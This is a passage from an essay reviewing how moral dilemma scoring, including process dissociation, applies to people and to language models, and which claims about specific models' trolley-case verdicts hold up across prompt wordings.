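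Their main evidence comes from process dissociation, which, like Lyu and colleagues' scoring, also uses dilemmas in which the harm does not lead to a better outcome. The two scores are:

utilitarian tendency U = rejections when harm doesn't help − rejections when harm helps

deontological tendency D = rejections when harm helps ÷ (1 − U)

Two people who each reject 40% of the sacrifices that would save more lives get the same usual score, even if they differ in how often they reject pointless harms. If one rejects 90% of the pointless harms, U is 0.50 and D is 0.80. If the other has fewer objections to harm and rejects only 50% of them, U is 0.10 and D is 0.44.

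Using this method, Conway and colleagues found that antisocial traits were associated with a weaker deontological tendency, not with a stronger utilitarian one. This confirms one part of Kahane's case, that a high score on the usual dilemmas can reflect indifference to harm. They also found that ordinary people have a concern with minimising harm that the usual score had obscured, which counters another part of that case.

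In an exchange on the Brains Blog, Conway and Kahane agree more than their titles suggest. Both reject the idea that a person's answers show loyalty to a moral theory. Conway compares the choice to renting an apartment or buying a house, which nobody does out of loyalty to "apartmentness". He thinks dilemmas are useful for studying the psychological processes behind a decision. Kahane doubts that they reveal much about how people approach other moral questions, such as how much of our own income we should give up for strangers.

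Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) point out in *Norm conflicts and morality* that the usual dilemmas also cannot separate respect for a norm from a preference for inaction. This matters for chatbots because their bias towards inaction is stronger than people's. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also found evidence for letting people skip a dilemma when they feel conflicted. This is a reason not to force models to choose either, since a non-answer may be the most accurate response.

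Correlations found in people cannot be assumed to hold for models, so a human link between approving of sacrifice and callousness does not show whether a model has either trait. But for any respondent, saying yes to the push does not imply impartial concern for everyone. In Marraffini and colleagues' benchmark, many models endorsed impartial concern more strongly than people did and also rejected harm more strongly. Process dissociation could also detect a model that says yes regardless of the question, because its U would be zero even though it would look perfectly utilitarian on the usual dilemmas.

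### Profile claims that survive

A claim about a model's moral profile can survive these objections if it is limited to one model snapshot, one family of cases and the range of prompts that the researchers tried. Himmelreich's data from March 2026 support at least two such claims. The GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024 rejected the push in the footbridge case under four short wordings. The o3-mini snapshot of 31 January 2025 favoured pulling the lever in all 700 replies to seven wordings, including the negated one.

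The o3-mini claim is better supported than the other because it passed the test with the reversed meanings. That does not make o3-mini a utilitarian model, since its approval of the push ranged from 2% to 71% depending on the wording. Neither claim covers conversations in which the user has already argued for one side.

Himmelreich suggests describing approval of pulling the lever as a utilitarian default, an answer that a model gives uniformly without responding to the features of the case. "Default" is a more cautious word than "commitment", but it may understate what some models do. GPT-4o approved of the lever and rejected the push when the prompts described both cases, so it was responding to some difference between them. Finding out whether that difference was a moral one would require new cases.

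Unstable verdicts can make a description of a single model unreliable but still support a comparison between models. For instance, the rate at which o3 and o3-mini approved of the push varied widely with the wording, but they always approved more often than GPT-4o did.

To support a wider claim, such as that a model rejects using people as a means, a researcher would have to predict in advance its verdicts on unfamiliar cases that involve using someone as a means, and on matched cases that don't. The predictions should hold under several wordings and on different days. Even then, the claim would apply only to the model tested. OpenAI has since retired o1-mini, the model behind the original "utilitarian turn", so nobody can now check whether its verdicts would have changed with different wording.
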